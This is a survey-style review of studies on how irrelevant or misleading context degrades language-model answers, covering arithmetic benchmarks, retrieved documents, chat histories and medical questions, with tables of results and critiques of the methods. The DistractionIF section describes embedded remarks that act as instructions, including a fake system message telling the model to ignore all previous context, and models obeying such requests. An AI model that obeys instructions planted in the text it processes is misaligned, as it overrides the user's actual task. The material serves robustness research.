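| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77.4% | 44.6% | 74.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0% | 61.0% | 81.2% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.4% | 73.4% | 85.4% | 32.0% |

The high rates under "Instruction:" are ambiguous, since a model might obey the statement as an order without believing it. The label "Reference:" avoids this problem, but it raised GPT-5.5's rate only from 72% to 80%. The drop to 11% under "Example:" is much larger and more relevant here, because it shows that one word can make a model disregard most of the planted answers.

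The label also affected which answer was more probable before the model wrote anything. In Qwen2.5-7B, the log-probability of the planted answer was 9.2 higher than that of the correct answer under "Instruction:" but 5.7 lower under "Example:".

The label's meaning seems to explain much of the effect, but not all of it. When Zhu and colleagues put a statement labelled "Reference:" inside an example, GPT-5.5 gave the planted answer 28% of the time, compared with 83% for "Reference:" alone. A model that reacted only to the keyword would not show such a drop. In Llama-3-8B, however, the invented label "Zorple:" produced the most planted answers, at 88%.

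A general instruction elsewhere in the prompt did not override the label's effect. When the final line asked GPT-5.5 to answer based on the reference above, the model gave the planted answer 99.6% of the time when the label was "Reference:" and 27% of the time when it was "Example:". Labels that software attaches automatically, such as "Reference:" above a retrieved passage, may likewise weaken a relevance instruction.

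The effect was smaller in less artificial prompts. When the wrong answer was part of a short passage, GPT-5.5 gave it 39% of the time under "Reference:" and 23% under "Example:". On arithmetic problems, it never adopted the answer from a misleading earlier solution. Zhu and colleagues tested only misleading context and make no claim about the mechanism inside the model, so their results don't show that a label would reduce the effect of a distractor.

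### Whether naming a distractor makes it worse

People told not to think of a white bear often find the thought harder to avoid. Contextual entrainment suggests that language models could have a similar problem, and that naming the distractor in an instruction might strengthen its effect.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, compared prompts that banned a concept ("Do not mention white bear") with prompts that requested it or left it out. They trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to detect the concept in the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B. At the layer with the largest difference, the average probe score was 0.79 for prompts that banned the concept, 0.76 for prompts that requested it and 0.16 for prompts that left it out. We would expect the probes to detect a banned concept here, because the scores average over all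 the tokens in the prompt, including the words of the ban. At the last token, the effect of the ban peaked in the first few layers and then faded.

Overall, banned concepts were less detectable than requested ones. The model's text was slightly closer in meaning to a banned concept than to one the prompt didn't mention. The paper also reports that the model never used the banned words, but this may be an artefact of its methods, which exclude outputs that broke the ban.

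Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) report a stronger rebound in *Don't Think of the White Bear*. They told nine open models not to mention a word, added up to 1,024 tokens of filler, and measured the probability of the forbidden word as the next token. In most models the word was more likely soon after the instruction than after the longest filler. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no such effect.

That comparison doesn't show that the instruction backfired. The prompts with the longest filler also contained the ban, so the result could just mean that models repeat recent words more readily than distant ones. Isolating the effect of "do not" requires a comparison with a prompt that mentions the same word in the same place without forbidding it. Mann and colleagues got more informative results by disabling attention heads one at a time. They found that 27% had been contributing to the rebound and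 30% had been suppressing the word. Mentioning a word and forbidding it may therefore push its probability in opposite directions, with a net effect that depends on the model.

Neither team tested an instruction to ignore a distractor while answering a question. The usual relevance instructions avoid most of the risk because they don't repeat the distractor's content. "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information" mentions neither Maria's neighbour nor shampoo, and Jiang and colleagues' instruction mentions the image but not what it shows. The risk is greater with an instruction such as "Ignore the claim that the capital is Munich", which repeats a possible wrong answer. Entrainment would probably raise the logit of "Munich", though the instruction to ignore the claim might lower it by more.

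## Arithmetic problems with an irrelevant sentence

Many of the experiments on instructions used false context, which tests whether a model can reject a claim. Shi and colleagues built GSM-IC, a set of school arithmetic problems, to test whether a model can leave out a sentence that may be true but is useless. Later researchers have reused its problems or written harder ones.

### Constructing GSM-IC

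Shi and colleagues took 100 problems from GSM8K, a widely used collection of school word problems, and kept only problems that at least one of their prompts could solve. Sixty of them need two steps and the rest need three to seven. The researchers then inserted one sentence just before the question, which varied in three ways:

- *Topic.* The sentence fits the story or concerns something else, such as a person's shoe size.
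- *Names.* It mentions a relative or neighbour of someone in the problem, or an unrelated person.
- *Numbers.* Its number is of similar size to those in the problem (within a factor of ten of at least one of them) or of a different size.

In one problem, Lucy has $65 in the bank, deposits $15 and withdraws $4. The inserted sentence gives her mother's monthly rent as $10. This sentence is on topic, mentions a relative and contains a number similar in size to the others. With each of three prompt styles, the model subtracted the rent and answered $66 instead of $76.

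Combining these properties produced 58,052 variants, nearly 600 for each original problem. The researchers checked by hand that the inserted sentences left the answers unchanged and reworded questions that had become ambiguous. For example, after a sentence about Kim's mother, "she" could mean Kim or her mother, so they replaced it with "Kim". To limit the cost, they tested only a random sample of 4,000 variants, about 40 for each original problem.

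Accuracy fell most when the irrelevant sentence was on-topic. When the prompt demonstrated step-by-step reasoning, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 81% of the variants with an off-topic sentence but only 63% of those with an on-topic one. Accuracy was 8 points lower when the sentence mentioned a relative or neighbour instead of an unrelated person, and 4 points lower when it used a number of similar size.

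### The effect of the instruction

The prompt contained the instruction, then a single *exemplar* (a solved problem for the model to imitate), then the problem to solve. The exemplar's style varied. A *chain-of-thought* exemplar shows step-by-step reasoning, a *least-to-most* exemplar first splits the problem into smaller questions, and a program exemplar gives the solution in Python. A *zero-shot* prompt has no exemplar, just an instruction to think step by step.

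The table shows the results in per cent. Macro accuracy is the stricter measure because a problem counts as solved only if the model solves every sampled variant of it.

| Model and prompt | Accuracy without the distractor | Micro accuracy, without → with instruction | Macro accuracy, without → with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002, chain-of-thought | 95.0 | 72.4 → 77.8 | 6 → 15 |
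| code-davinci-002, least-to-most | 94.0 | 77.5 → 80.6 | 18 → 25 |
| code-davinci-002, program | 83.0 | 54.4 → 56.7 | 5 → 6 |
| code-davinci-002, zero-shot | 44.0 | 29.0 → 30.5 | 1 → 1 |
| text-davinci-003, chain-of-thought | 80.0 | 68.4 → 71.3 | 9 → 12 |
| text-davinci-003, least-to-most | 81.0 | 76.3 → 76.7 | 5 → 5 |

The largest gain was 5.4 points, for code-davinci-002 with a chain-of-thought prompt. The distractors had lowered that model's score by 22.6 points, so the instruction recovered about a quarter of the loss. It recovered about the same share for text-davinci-003 with a chain-of-thought prompt, and less in the other rows. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 to follow instructions better, but with both prompts it gained fewer points than code-davinci-002.

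Comparing the original problems with the variants that contain distractors probably overstates how much the distractors hurt accuracy. The chain-of-thought prompt solved 95% of the original problems but only 60% of a broader GSM8K sample, because Shi and colleagues had selected problems that their prompts could solve. Some of the original successes may have been lucky, and any change to the text could have undone them. Comparing prompts with and without the instruction avoids this bias, since both are tested on the same variants.

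Macro accuracy more than doubled with the instruction in the first row, but the model still got at least one variant wrong for 85 of the 100 problems. Each problem has about 40 variants, and one distracting sentence is enough to make the model fail the problem. If errors had fallen at random, a model with a micro accuracy of 72.4% would almost certainly not have solved every variant of any problem. It did so for six, so the errors must have been concentrated on certain problems.

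The averages also obscure a drop in accuracy on longer problems. With text-davinci-003 and least-to-most prompting, the instruction raised accuracy on two-step problems from 78.0% to 80.5% but lowered it on longer ones from 73.6% to 70.9%. The longer variants come from only 40 original problems, so trouble with a few of them could explain the drop. With code-davinci-002 and the same kind of prompt, micro accuracy on the longer problems hardly changed (81.5% to 81.3%), but macro accuracy rose from 20% to 35%, because the model made about as many errors as before but on fewer of the original problems.

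The gains came from the words about irrelevant information rather than from having an instruction at all, since the companion sentence about grade school math had no significant effect on its own. Shi and colleagues also tested whether the instruction makes the model ignore information it needs, using ordinary problems from GSM8K and another arithmetic set, SVAMP. Adding the instruction to the standard prompts changed accuracy by between −1.5 and +1.3 points, with no consistent direction.

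They also tried the instruction on football reports from DROP, a reading benchmark whose long passages contain facts that a question doesn't need. A typical question asks for the combined length of two touchdowns. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 2.6 points across two models and two prompt styles. These gains are smaller than the best result on GSM-IC, but they show that the instruction can also help when the irrelevant facts were already in the text rather than inserted by researchers.

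### Exemplars with distractors and majority voting

A prompt can also demonstrate how to ignore a distractor. The standard exemplar in GSM-IC is a problem about how many apples Elsa and Anna have together. Shi and colleagues added "Liz has 4 peaches" to the problem and left the solution unchanged, so it didn't mention the peaches.

Their other alternative was *self-consistency*, in which the model solves each problem several times with some randomness and the most common answer is used as the final one. They used 20 attempts per problem. The table compares the methods for code-davinci-002, with micro accuracy before the slash and macro accuracy after it.

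| Prompt | No remedy | Instruction | Distractor in the exemplar | Both | Vote over 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 72.4 / 6 | 77.8 / 15 | 76.8 / 14 | 78.1 / 17 | 88.1 / 30 |
| Least-to-most | 77.5 / 18 | 80.6 / 25 | 80.7 / 28 | 82.8 / 28 | 93.4 / 45 |
| Program | 54.4 / 5 | 56.7 / 6 | 62.2 / 9 | 63.2 / 12 | 74.6 / 13 |

For the first two prompts, the instruction did about as well as the demonstration. For programs, the demonstration helped more, perhaps because it shows the model not to define a variable for an irrelevant quantity. Combining the two brought only small further gains.

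More exemplars didn't make the model more robust. Using four chain-of-thought exemplars without distractors instead of one raised accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems from 60.3% to 66.3%, but weakened the effect of the instruction on problems of more than two steps. With one exemplar, the instruction raised accuracy on these problems from 70.8% to 76.0%, but with four, it raised accuracy only from 69.4% to 70.6%. Shi and colleagues suggest that the model overfits to the exemplars. One line about irrelevant information may have less effect in a prompt full of problems where every number matters.

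Voting did much better than either remedy, but it requires 20 solutions instead of one. It also improves arithmetic in general, raising zero-shot accuracy on the original problems from 44% to 76%, so not all of the gain comes from resistance to distractors. Normalised accuracy, which accounts for this general improvement, still rose from 76% to 92% for chain-of-thought prompts.

With chain-of-thought prompts, at least one of the 20 attempts was correct for 99.7% of the variants, but the vote chose the correct answer for only 88.1%. For about one variant in nine, the model produced the right answer but gave a wrong one at least as often. Voting removes errors that differ between attempts, but not an error that the distractor causes in most of them. Even at the best macro accuracy, 45%, most of the problems had at least one variant for which the vote chose a wrong answer.

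### Rewriting the problem first

An instruction leaves the distractor in the prompt, where it can still affect the answer. Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, had the model remove it instead. The name refers to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). The method has two steps:

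1. The model receives the whole prompt and writes out only the part that is "related and useful", followed by the question.
2. The model receives this new text, without the original, and answers the question.

In one GSM-IC problem, Megan has 5 pieces of candy, Mary has three times as many and then gets 10 more, and Max has 1,000 more books than Mary. LLaMA-2-70B-chat put Max's 1,000 into its equation and concluded that Mary had 328 pieces. The model correctly answered 25 when given a rewritten version without the sentence about Max.

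Rewriting raised LLaMA's accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3% on problems with on-topic distractors, and by about 12 points on problems with randomly chosen distractors. A plain instruction to ignore irrelevant sentences produced no consistent improvement. The apparent conflict with Shi and colleagues' results may be due to the prompts. Weston and Sukhbaatar used prompts without exemplars, and the instruction barely helped Shi and colleagues' zero-shot prompt either. Exemplars may help a model act on the instruction, but the two studies also used different models, so this comparison can't establish that exemplars explain the difference.

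A second experiment shows why it helps to discard the original prompt. Weston and Sukhbaatar asked a model factual questions, added the user's tentative opinion about the answer, and instructed the model to answer in an unbiased way. The opinion was sometimes right, but it was often misleading rather than merely irrelevant.

| Prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Question with opinion | 62.8% |
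| Question with opinion, plus instruction | 71.7% |
| Rewritten question, with the original kept alongside | 74.5% |
| Rewritten question only | 80.3% |
| Question without opinion | 82.0% |

When the original stayed in the prompt, the model lost almost six points of accuracy, even though it also had the clean version. The instruction was weakest when the user suggested a wrong answer. The model was then right 38% of the time, compared with 82% in the no-context condition. When the user suggested the right answer, the model was right 92% of the time, so the opinion was still affecting its answers. Rewriting removed most of the harm from wrong suggestions but also the benefit of correct ones.

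The extra step takes time and computation, especially if the model must copy a long document. Weston and Sukhbaatar suggest that the model could list only the parts to leave out. A more serious risk is that the rewrite omits something necessary. If it had dropped Mary's 10 extra pieces of candy, the second step could not have recovered them. The researchers noticed that weaker models sometimes cut off long passages while copying, but did not measure how often. Keeping the original text guards against such losses but also brings back the distractor.

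*Enhancing Robustness in Large Language Models* (2024) tests a related method called Analysis to Filtration, in which the model analyses the problem to identify irrelevant information, then filters it out before solving. The test set, GSMIR, contains school arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences closely related to the topic. The method improved accuracy with several styles of prompt, whereas a plain instruction to ignore irrelevant information lowered it. The paper's explanation, which is only a conjecture, is that without the analysis step the model also disregarded context it needed, which would be over-correction.

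Filtering also can't correct arithmetic errors. With filtering, the model solved 64.8% of the GSMIR problems when it reasoned step by step, but only 21.8% with a standard prompt. Filtering helped little with the standard prompt, apparently because most of the model's errors there were mistakes in calculation.

### Clauses that suggest a calculation

Many of the GSM-IC sentences are easy for a person to dismiss, such as one giving a neighbour's shoe size in a problem about the price of soap. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh-Vahid and colleagues (2024) wrote distractors that look like part of the calculation. They called the test GSM-NoOp because the added clauses require no operation.

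In a well-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The small kiwis still count, so the total is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama-3-8B both subtracted five and answered 185.

| Model | Accuracy without the clause | Accuracy with the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 74.6% | 18.6% |
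| Gemma-2-27B | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |

These were strong models in 2024, and GPT-4o's loss of 32 points is larger than the 23 points that code-davinci-002 lost on GSM-IC with a chain-of-thought prompt. But some clauses are less clearly irrelevant than the one about small kiwis. One question asks how much more 10 loaves of bread cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer is $60, the difference in the purchase price. The o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. Their answer is wrong on a literal reading, but the word "if" makes the donation look like a condition of the question, and some people might interpret it the same way.

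Demonstrations helped much less on GSM-NoOp than on GSM-IC. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave the models eight exemplars from other GSM-NoOp problems, each with a solution that ignored the extra clause. Llama-3-8B did no better, and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse. The researchers also tried eight solved versions of the same problem without the clause, so the model only had to repeat the method with new numbers. This helped some weaker models considerably, but others hardly at all. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) also found mixed effects in tests of Llama-2 models with 16 exemplars and added distracting numbers. Larger models did better on complex problems, but not consistently on simple ones.

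Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. The errors do look like learned patterns. For example, models often multiplied when a problem mentioned a discount, regardless of the context. But nearly every number in a school problem matters, so a model that tries to use them all is following a rule that normally works. The prompts never warned that a problem might contain irrelevant information, so the test doesn't show how many of the errors such a warning would have prevented.

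### More distractors and longer problems

GSM-IC and GSM-NoOp add one distractor at a time. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) varies the number with GSM-DC, a benchmark of problems generated from networks of quantities. The problems contain statements such as "The number of each Arts Campus's T&T Supermarket equals 3". Some of the quantities are needed to find the answer, and the others are distractors, which a program can add without changing the solution. Because the program has the correct solution path, it can check every step of the model's work.

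On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with 15, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Step accuracy counts a solution only if every intermediate equation is correct, and all calculations are modulo 5, so 3 + 2 equals 0. In one example, GPT-4o-mini followed the right path but worked out 3 − 4 as 0 instead of 4. Final-answer accuracy was less sensitive to the distractors. The low scores with a single distractor suggest that much of the difficulty comes from the unusual arithmetic and the strict marking.

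Yang and colleagues report that additional distractors do more harm on longer problems. That trend is plausible, but their fitted curve is hard to reconcile with the published scores. For Grok on five-step problems, the curve implies that going from one distractor to 15 nearly quadruples the error rate, while the accuracies above imply a rise from 57% to 81%.

The researchers also trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on 30,000 problems to see whether it could learn to ignore distractors. The table shows its step accuracy on problems of up to 15 steps, the maximum in its training data.

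| Training problems | Test without distractors | Test with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| No distractors | 82.0% | 35.9% |
| Few distractors | 67.3% | 64.8% |
| Many distractors | 82.3% | 78.0% |

Training with many distractors removed most of the accuracy loss without lowering accuracy on clean problems. The instruction achieved far less on GSM-IC, but the comparison is loose because the model was trained on the same kind of problem it was tested on. On problems of 16 to 22 steps with distractors, accuracy was still only 19%, compared with 13% after training without distractors.

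### Which failures persist

At least some capable open models still turn irrelevant numbers into calculations. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, rebuilt GSM-NoOp, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released, and tested Llama-3.3-70B on it. The model solved 4,752 of the problems without the irrelevant clause. With the clause, it gave a wrong answer and used the clause's number in its reasoning on 720 problems, about 14% of the total if the set had the usual 50 versions of each of 100 problems. The errors were again concentrated, coming from only 37 of the 100 underlying problems.

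For each problem, Qu and Gomes wrote a harmless comparison clause containing the same number as the NoOp clause, for instance as part of a description. They picked cases that the model solved with the harmless clause but not with the NoOp clause. As the model processed the NoOp version, they replaced the hidden states of the problem's tokens with those from the harmless version, one layer at a time. Up to layer 22 of 80, the replacement fully restored the probability of the correct answer. By layer 36, it had almost no effect.

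Qu and Gomes had already found that, between these layers, the model selects which operations to perform before it fills in the numbers. The distractor therefore seems to disrupt the choice of operations rather than the arithmetic. In the kiwi problem, the error would be including a subtraction at all. A relevance instruction would have to prevent that, but they did not test one.

They did correct some of the errors by changing the output of the model's attention heads. Doubling the output of 134 heads that tended to suppress use of the distractor corrected 51% of the wrong answers, while doubling that of a similar number of random heads elsewhere corrected 19%. But doubling the output of heads that promoted its use also corrected 33%, so the intervention is not very specific. On four other tasks, Kukreja and colleagues recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy by stopping about ten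 heads from attending to irrelevant text.

Evidence on newer commercial models is less direct. *BrainBench* (2026) includes a category of questions overloaded with red herrings. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 93% of them correctly, and the older GPT-4o Mini answered 40%. *BrainBench* does not include the same questions without the red herrings, so it is unclear how many of the errors the red herrings caused.

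Other tests alter the problem without adding anything irrelevant. In the *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), rearranging the text of mathematics problems reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy by an average of 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 solved 97% of a sample of GSM8K problems, but only 82% under the more damaging of two kinds of corrupted spelling. High scores on clean problems therefore don't guarantee robustness, but coping with misspelled words is a different skill from recognising that a sentence about a mother's rent is irrelevant.

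The arithmetic experiments that included a relevance instruction all used models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may make fewer errors on simple GSM-IC sentences, leaving the instruction less to correct. The NoOp clauses would be a harder test, since the model would have to recognise that a number is irrelevant even though it seems to need subtracting.

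## Retrieved documents, chat histories and text that looks like an instruction

Prompts to deployed models may contain pages of search results, a long conversation about something else, or a document with editors' comments left in. The irrelevant text is rarely a single planted sentence, as it is in GSM-IC. Studies of such prompts have mostly found that prompting helps little and that some kinds of training help more, but few of them fairly compared training with a plain instruction to ignore irrelevant text.

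### Long documents and unrelated conversations

*Lost in the Noise* tests seven models that write out their reasoning on a collection of eleven existing benchmarks called NoisyBench. The tasks include questions about retrieved documents, mathematics, tests for social bias, and customer service with software tools. The researchers ran each of 2,766 questions in four versions:

- *No distractor.* The model sees only the original task.
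- *Random documents.* The prompt also contains unrelated encyclopedia-style articles.
- *Random chat history.* The prompt also contains real conversations between other users and a chatbot.
- *Hard negatives.* The prompt also contains text that resembles the question but should not help to answer it.

For the document questions, the hard negatives came with the original benchmarks. For the other tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them and then checked that they didn't change or reveal the correct answer. The distractors typically exceeded 12,000 tokens, whereas Wang and colleagues had added about 21 words.

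| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Random chat | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

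The paper's abstract reports a drop of up to 80% in "state-of-the-art" models, but that figure comes from the small model in the last row. The figure is also high because the table shows harmonic means, which give extra weight to low scores, and this model's score on retail customer service fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The ordinary average of its eleven scores fell by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8. For Gemini-2.5-Pro with hard negatives, the ordinary average fell by 29%, compared with 38% for the harmonic mean. These losses are still large, but they varied greatly by task. Gemini's score fell from 84 to 33 on one set of document questions and only from 88 to 83 on competition mathematics.

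Some of the hard negatives may be relevant to the questions they are meant to distract from. One bias question mentions two parents, Noor and Miguel, and asks which one strictly obeys their husband. The intended answer is that there isn't enough information. With the hard negative added, the model chose Noor, and its reasoning refers to a passage in which Noor listens to her husband and accepts his view. If the passage did describe that, it is relevant to the question, and a person might have used it too.

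The paper also says that random distractors cut Gemini-2.5-Pro's score on the bias test from 94.0 to 60.5, but its table lists that result under hard negatives. Random documents lowered the score only to 90.0.

Giving the models tools, such as a search function and a calculator, made them more accurate on clean questions but less accurate when the prompt contained distractors. The paper suggests that a mistake based on a distractor carries over into later steps. Unrelated conversations did the most harm when they came after the question, because the models tended to reply to the last message of the conversation instead of answering the question.

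### Prompting, fine-tuning and rewards on NoisyBench

The researchers tried to reduce these losses in three models, using a prompt format called Corpus-in-Context and two training methods that change a model's weights. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model to reproduce example responses. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts each training question several times, a rule scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

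A model rewarded only for its final answer can be right from memory or by luck even if it used the wrong passage. The researchers therefore added a *rationale-aware reward*. The model has to copy or paraphrase the helpful information into a marked part of its response, and a second model compares this with a reference passage and awards one point or none.

| Model and distractor | No remedy | Prompt format | Fine-tuning | Reward for the answer | Reward for answer and passage |
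|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, documents | 35.7 | 34.8 | 21.2 | 38.1 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, chat | 34.8 | 32.6 | 21.7 | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, hard negatives | 24.6 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek 8B, documents | 11.6 | 12.0 | 8.9 | 19.5 | 23.9 |
| DeepSeek 8B, chat | 23.0 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 21.6 | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek 8B, hard negatives | 6.3 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, documents | 45.5 | 45.6 | 32.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 |
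| Qwen3-30B, chat | 49.4 | 48.6 | 34.6 | 50.3 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-30B, hard negatives | 41.6 | 42.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

The 55.5 in the top row looks like an error, because the harmonic mean of the eleven scores behind it is 44.6. In the other rows, rewarding the passage as well as the answer added 0.2 to 4.9 points. The two small models gained substantially from reinforcement learning, but Qwen3-30B gained at most 2.8 points compared with no remedy. The trained model also did better on questions without distractors, so some of the gain comes from better answers in general.

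Fine-tuning did worse than the prompt format in seven of the nine rows, and worse than no remedy in eight. The researchers attribute this to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training erases abilities the model already had.

They also tested three methods of *context engineering*, which use a language model to improve the prompt or maintain notes for later tasks. None helped noticeably. The methods removed only some of the irrelevant material and sometimes discarded information the task required.

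*Lost in the Noise* concludes that prompting fails to make models robust, but Corpus-in-Context is a poor substitute for an instruction to ignore irrelevant context. It is meant to help a model find and use information in a large collection of documents, which doesn't suit a test where every document is irrelevant. In a published example, the question mentions asking both wealthy and poor people for help, then asks who is incompetent. The correct answer is "Not known". The model went through the random documents one by one, reported finding a book that called Donald Trump incompetent, and then chose "poor people" as the most convincing option.

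The trained models may even have had a warning that the prompted ones lacked, since a published response from a fine-tuned model refers to the user saying that some of the information helps and some is distracting. The trained models also had more data to learn from, because they were trained on many questions with the same three kinds of distractor as the test. The test questions were different, and the researchers checked for overlap, but the prompted models had no comparable set of examples.

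### Stray remarks that look like instructions

DistractionIF, a benchmark by Su and colleagues, uses texts that contain stray remarks. In one example, the task is to extract names, places, times and events from a report on a server failure. In comments below the report, one coworker asks for lines of at most 15 characters, another wants any Python code to follow a style guide, and a manager wants a numbered list for a weekly summary. The model should extract the information and ignore all three requests.

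To create each case, the researchers chose one of 13 tasks and three remarks from a pool of more than 40. Gemini 3 Pro then wrote a text containing the remarks, a correct response, and five yes-or-no criteria: one for completing the task, one for ignoring each of the three remarks, and one for using the right format. A response passes only if it meets all five, so a model with a 90% chance of meeting each criterion independently would pass only 59% of the time. GPT-4o graded the responses, and the researchers found few mistakes when they checked 200 of its judgments for each of several models.

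Most of the remarks look like ordinary text left over from office work, but a few are worded like attacks. For example, a lighthouse keeper story that the model has to continue contains a fake system message to ignore all previous context.

Larger Qwen3 models did worse. With written-out reasoning switched off, the average pass rate fell from 66.0% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 37.6% for the 235-billion-parameter one. Switching reasoning on made the smaller models worse but helped the three with a *mixture-of-experts* design, in which only part of the network processes each token. But on NoisyBench, larger Qwen3 models were somewhat more robust, although the 14B and 32B versions were nearly identical. Recognising that a document is irrelevant seems to be a different skill from not following the instructions in a relevant one.

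Su and colleagues suggest that larger models over-interpret the text. A small model treats it as one block, while a large one picks out a main body and takes the comments as requests about it. As evidence, the researchers measured *perplexity*, which is low when a model finds a text probable:

perplexity = exp( −average log-probability per token )

They collected 131 cases in which Qwen3-235B failed all five criteria. They then compared the probabilities that other Qwen3 models assigned to its distracted responses and to the correct ones.

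| Model | Perplexity, correct response | Perplexity, distracted response | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5.33 | 11.96 | 2.24 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.98 | 15.27 | 2.55 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.85 | 8.77 | 1.81 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.00 | 5.80 | 1.45 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.37 | 4.46 | 1.32 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.85 | 3.69 | 1.30 |

The logarithm of the ratio is roughly a decision margin per token, and it shrinks from 0.81 in the smallest model to 0.26 in the largest. The researchers conclude that larger models lose the ability to distinguish the two kinds of response. But the distracted responses came from the largest Qwen3 model and the correct ones from Gemini. Larger Qwen3 models may assign higher probability to the distracted responses partly because their own writing is more similar to that of the largest model. Distracted responses from an unrelated model would have been a better test.

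Reinforcement learning on 2,000 new cases made Qwen3-8B more robust. The reward was the share of the five criteria the model met. Every training case put the task and the text in a single message, but the model also improved when they were in separate messages.

| Position of the task instruction | Pass rate before training | Pass rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Same message as the text | 54.0% | 66.0% |
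| Later message than the text | 63.4% | 66.3% |
| System prompt, before the user's text | 60.0% | 75.5% |

Scores on two general tests of instruction following rose by less than a point, so the training didn't make the model worse at following real requests. But the training cases came from the same generator as the test, so the results don't show whether the improvement extends to other kinds of remark.

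Every prompt in DistractionIF states the task explicitly, and many mark where the text begins and ends. With these prompts, Qwen3-8B passed more than half of the cases before training, but Qwen3-235B failed about 62%. The published prompts don't tell the model to treat requests inside the text as data, so the experiment shows that stating the task clearly is not enough to prevent these failures, but it doesn't show that a relevance instruction would fail.

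It also lacks a no-context condition. Some models might number the extracted names even without the manager's comment, and the marking would count that as obeying the comment.

### Irrelevant remarks in medical questions

Two studies of medical questions tested an instruction to ignore irrelevant information. *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) added one sentence to questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Some of the added sentences use a medical term figuratively. In one, a boy with a urinary infection jokes that a mystery novel has a plot "as twisted as a single-stranded DNA", which led GPT-4o to choose a virus with single-stranded DNA. Others attribute a condition to someone other than the patient, such as an aunt's friend who carries candy because of low blood sugar.

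Accuracy fell by 1.3 to 17.9 percentage points, depending on the model and the kind of sentence. General open models lost almost 11 points on average and proprietary ones almost 4. On the questions with figurative terms, telling the models to ignore irrelevant information had no significant effect (p = 0.341). A large and consistent benefit would probably have been visible, but the test doesn't prove that the effect was zero.

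Medical fine-tuning did not reliably help either. Only one of two medical models built on Llama-3-8B was significantly more robust than the original. This is weak evidence about training against distractors, though, because the fine-tuning was meant to teach medicine.

Hong, Son and colleagues (2026), in *EXCISE*, made a harder version. For each question, a language model wrote eight candidate sentences for every wrong option, and the researchers kept the one that misled that model most. They tested an instruction based on earlier work, as well as System 2 Attention, which has the model rewrite the question before answering. Their own method, EXCISE, blocks attention to a suspicious sentence in three steps:

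1. It blocks each sentence of the case in turn and measures how far the decision margin between the two leading options falls.
2. It selects the sentence with the largest effect, which could be a distractor or an important symptom.
3. It compares the model's hidden states for that sentence with those for the rest of the case, and keeps the block only if they fit together poorly.

| Model | No distractor | Distractor, no remedy | Instruction | Rewriting | EXCISE |
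|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.4% | 33.7% | 33.2% | 36.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.7% | 40.7% | 40.5% | 55.7% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3-Meerkat-8B | 63.0% | 37.7% | 37.6% | 45.8% | 59.2% |

The instruction recovered none of the lost accuracy in any of the three models. On the questions from Vishwanath and colleagues, it changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +0.5 points. EXCISE recovered most of the loss without training, but lowered accuracy by about 2 points on the same questions without distractors. The models therefore had the information needed to find the distractor, but the instruction did not make them use it.

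In these tests, the models had to choose an option immediately, so they couldn't first work out what was irrelevant. Step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy with distractors from 33.7% to 44.2%. But asking the models to identify irrelevant information before they reasoned lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 5.5 points, compared with reasoning alone. A model can identify a distractor and still use it. In one case, a patient's aunt mentions that her parrot has teardrop-shaped feathers. Llama-3.1-8B called the parrot a red herring, then used it as a clue and chose "teardrop cells".

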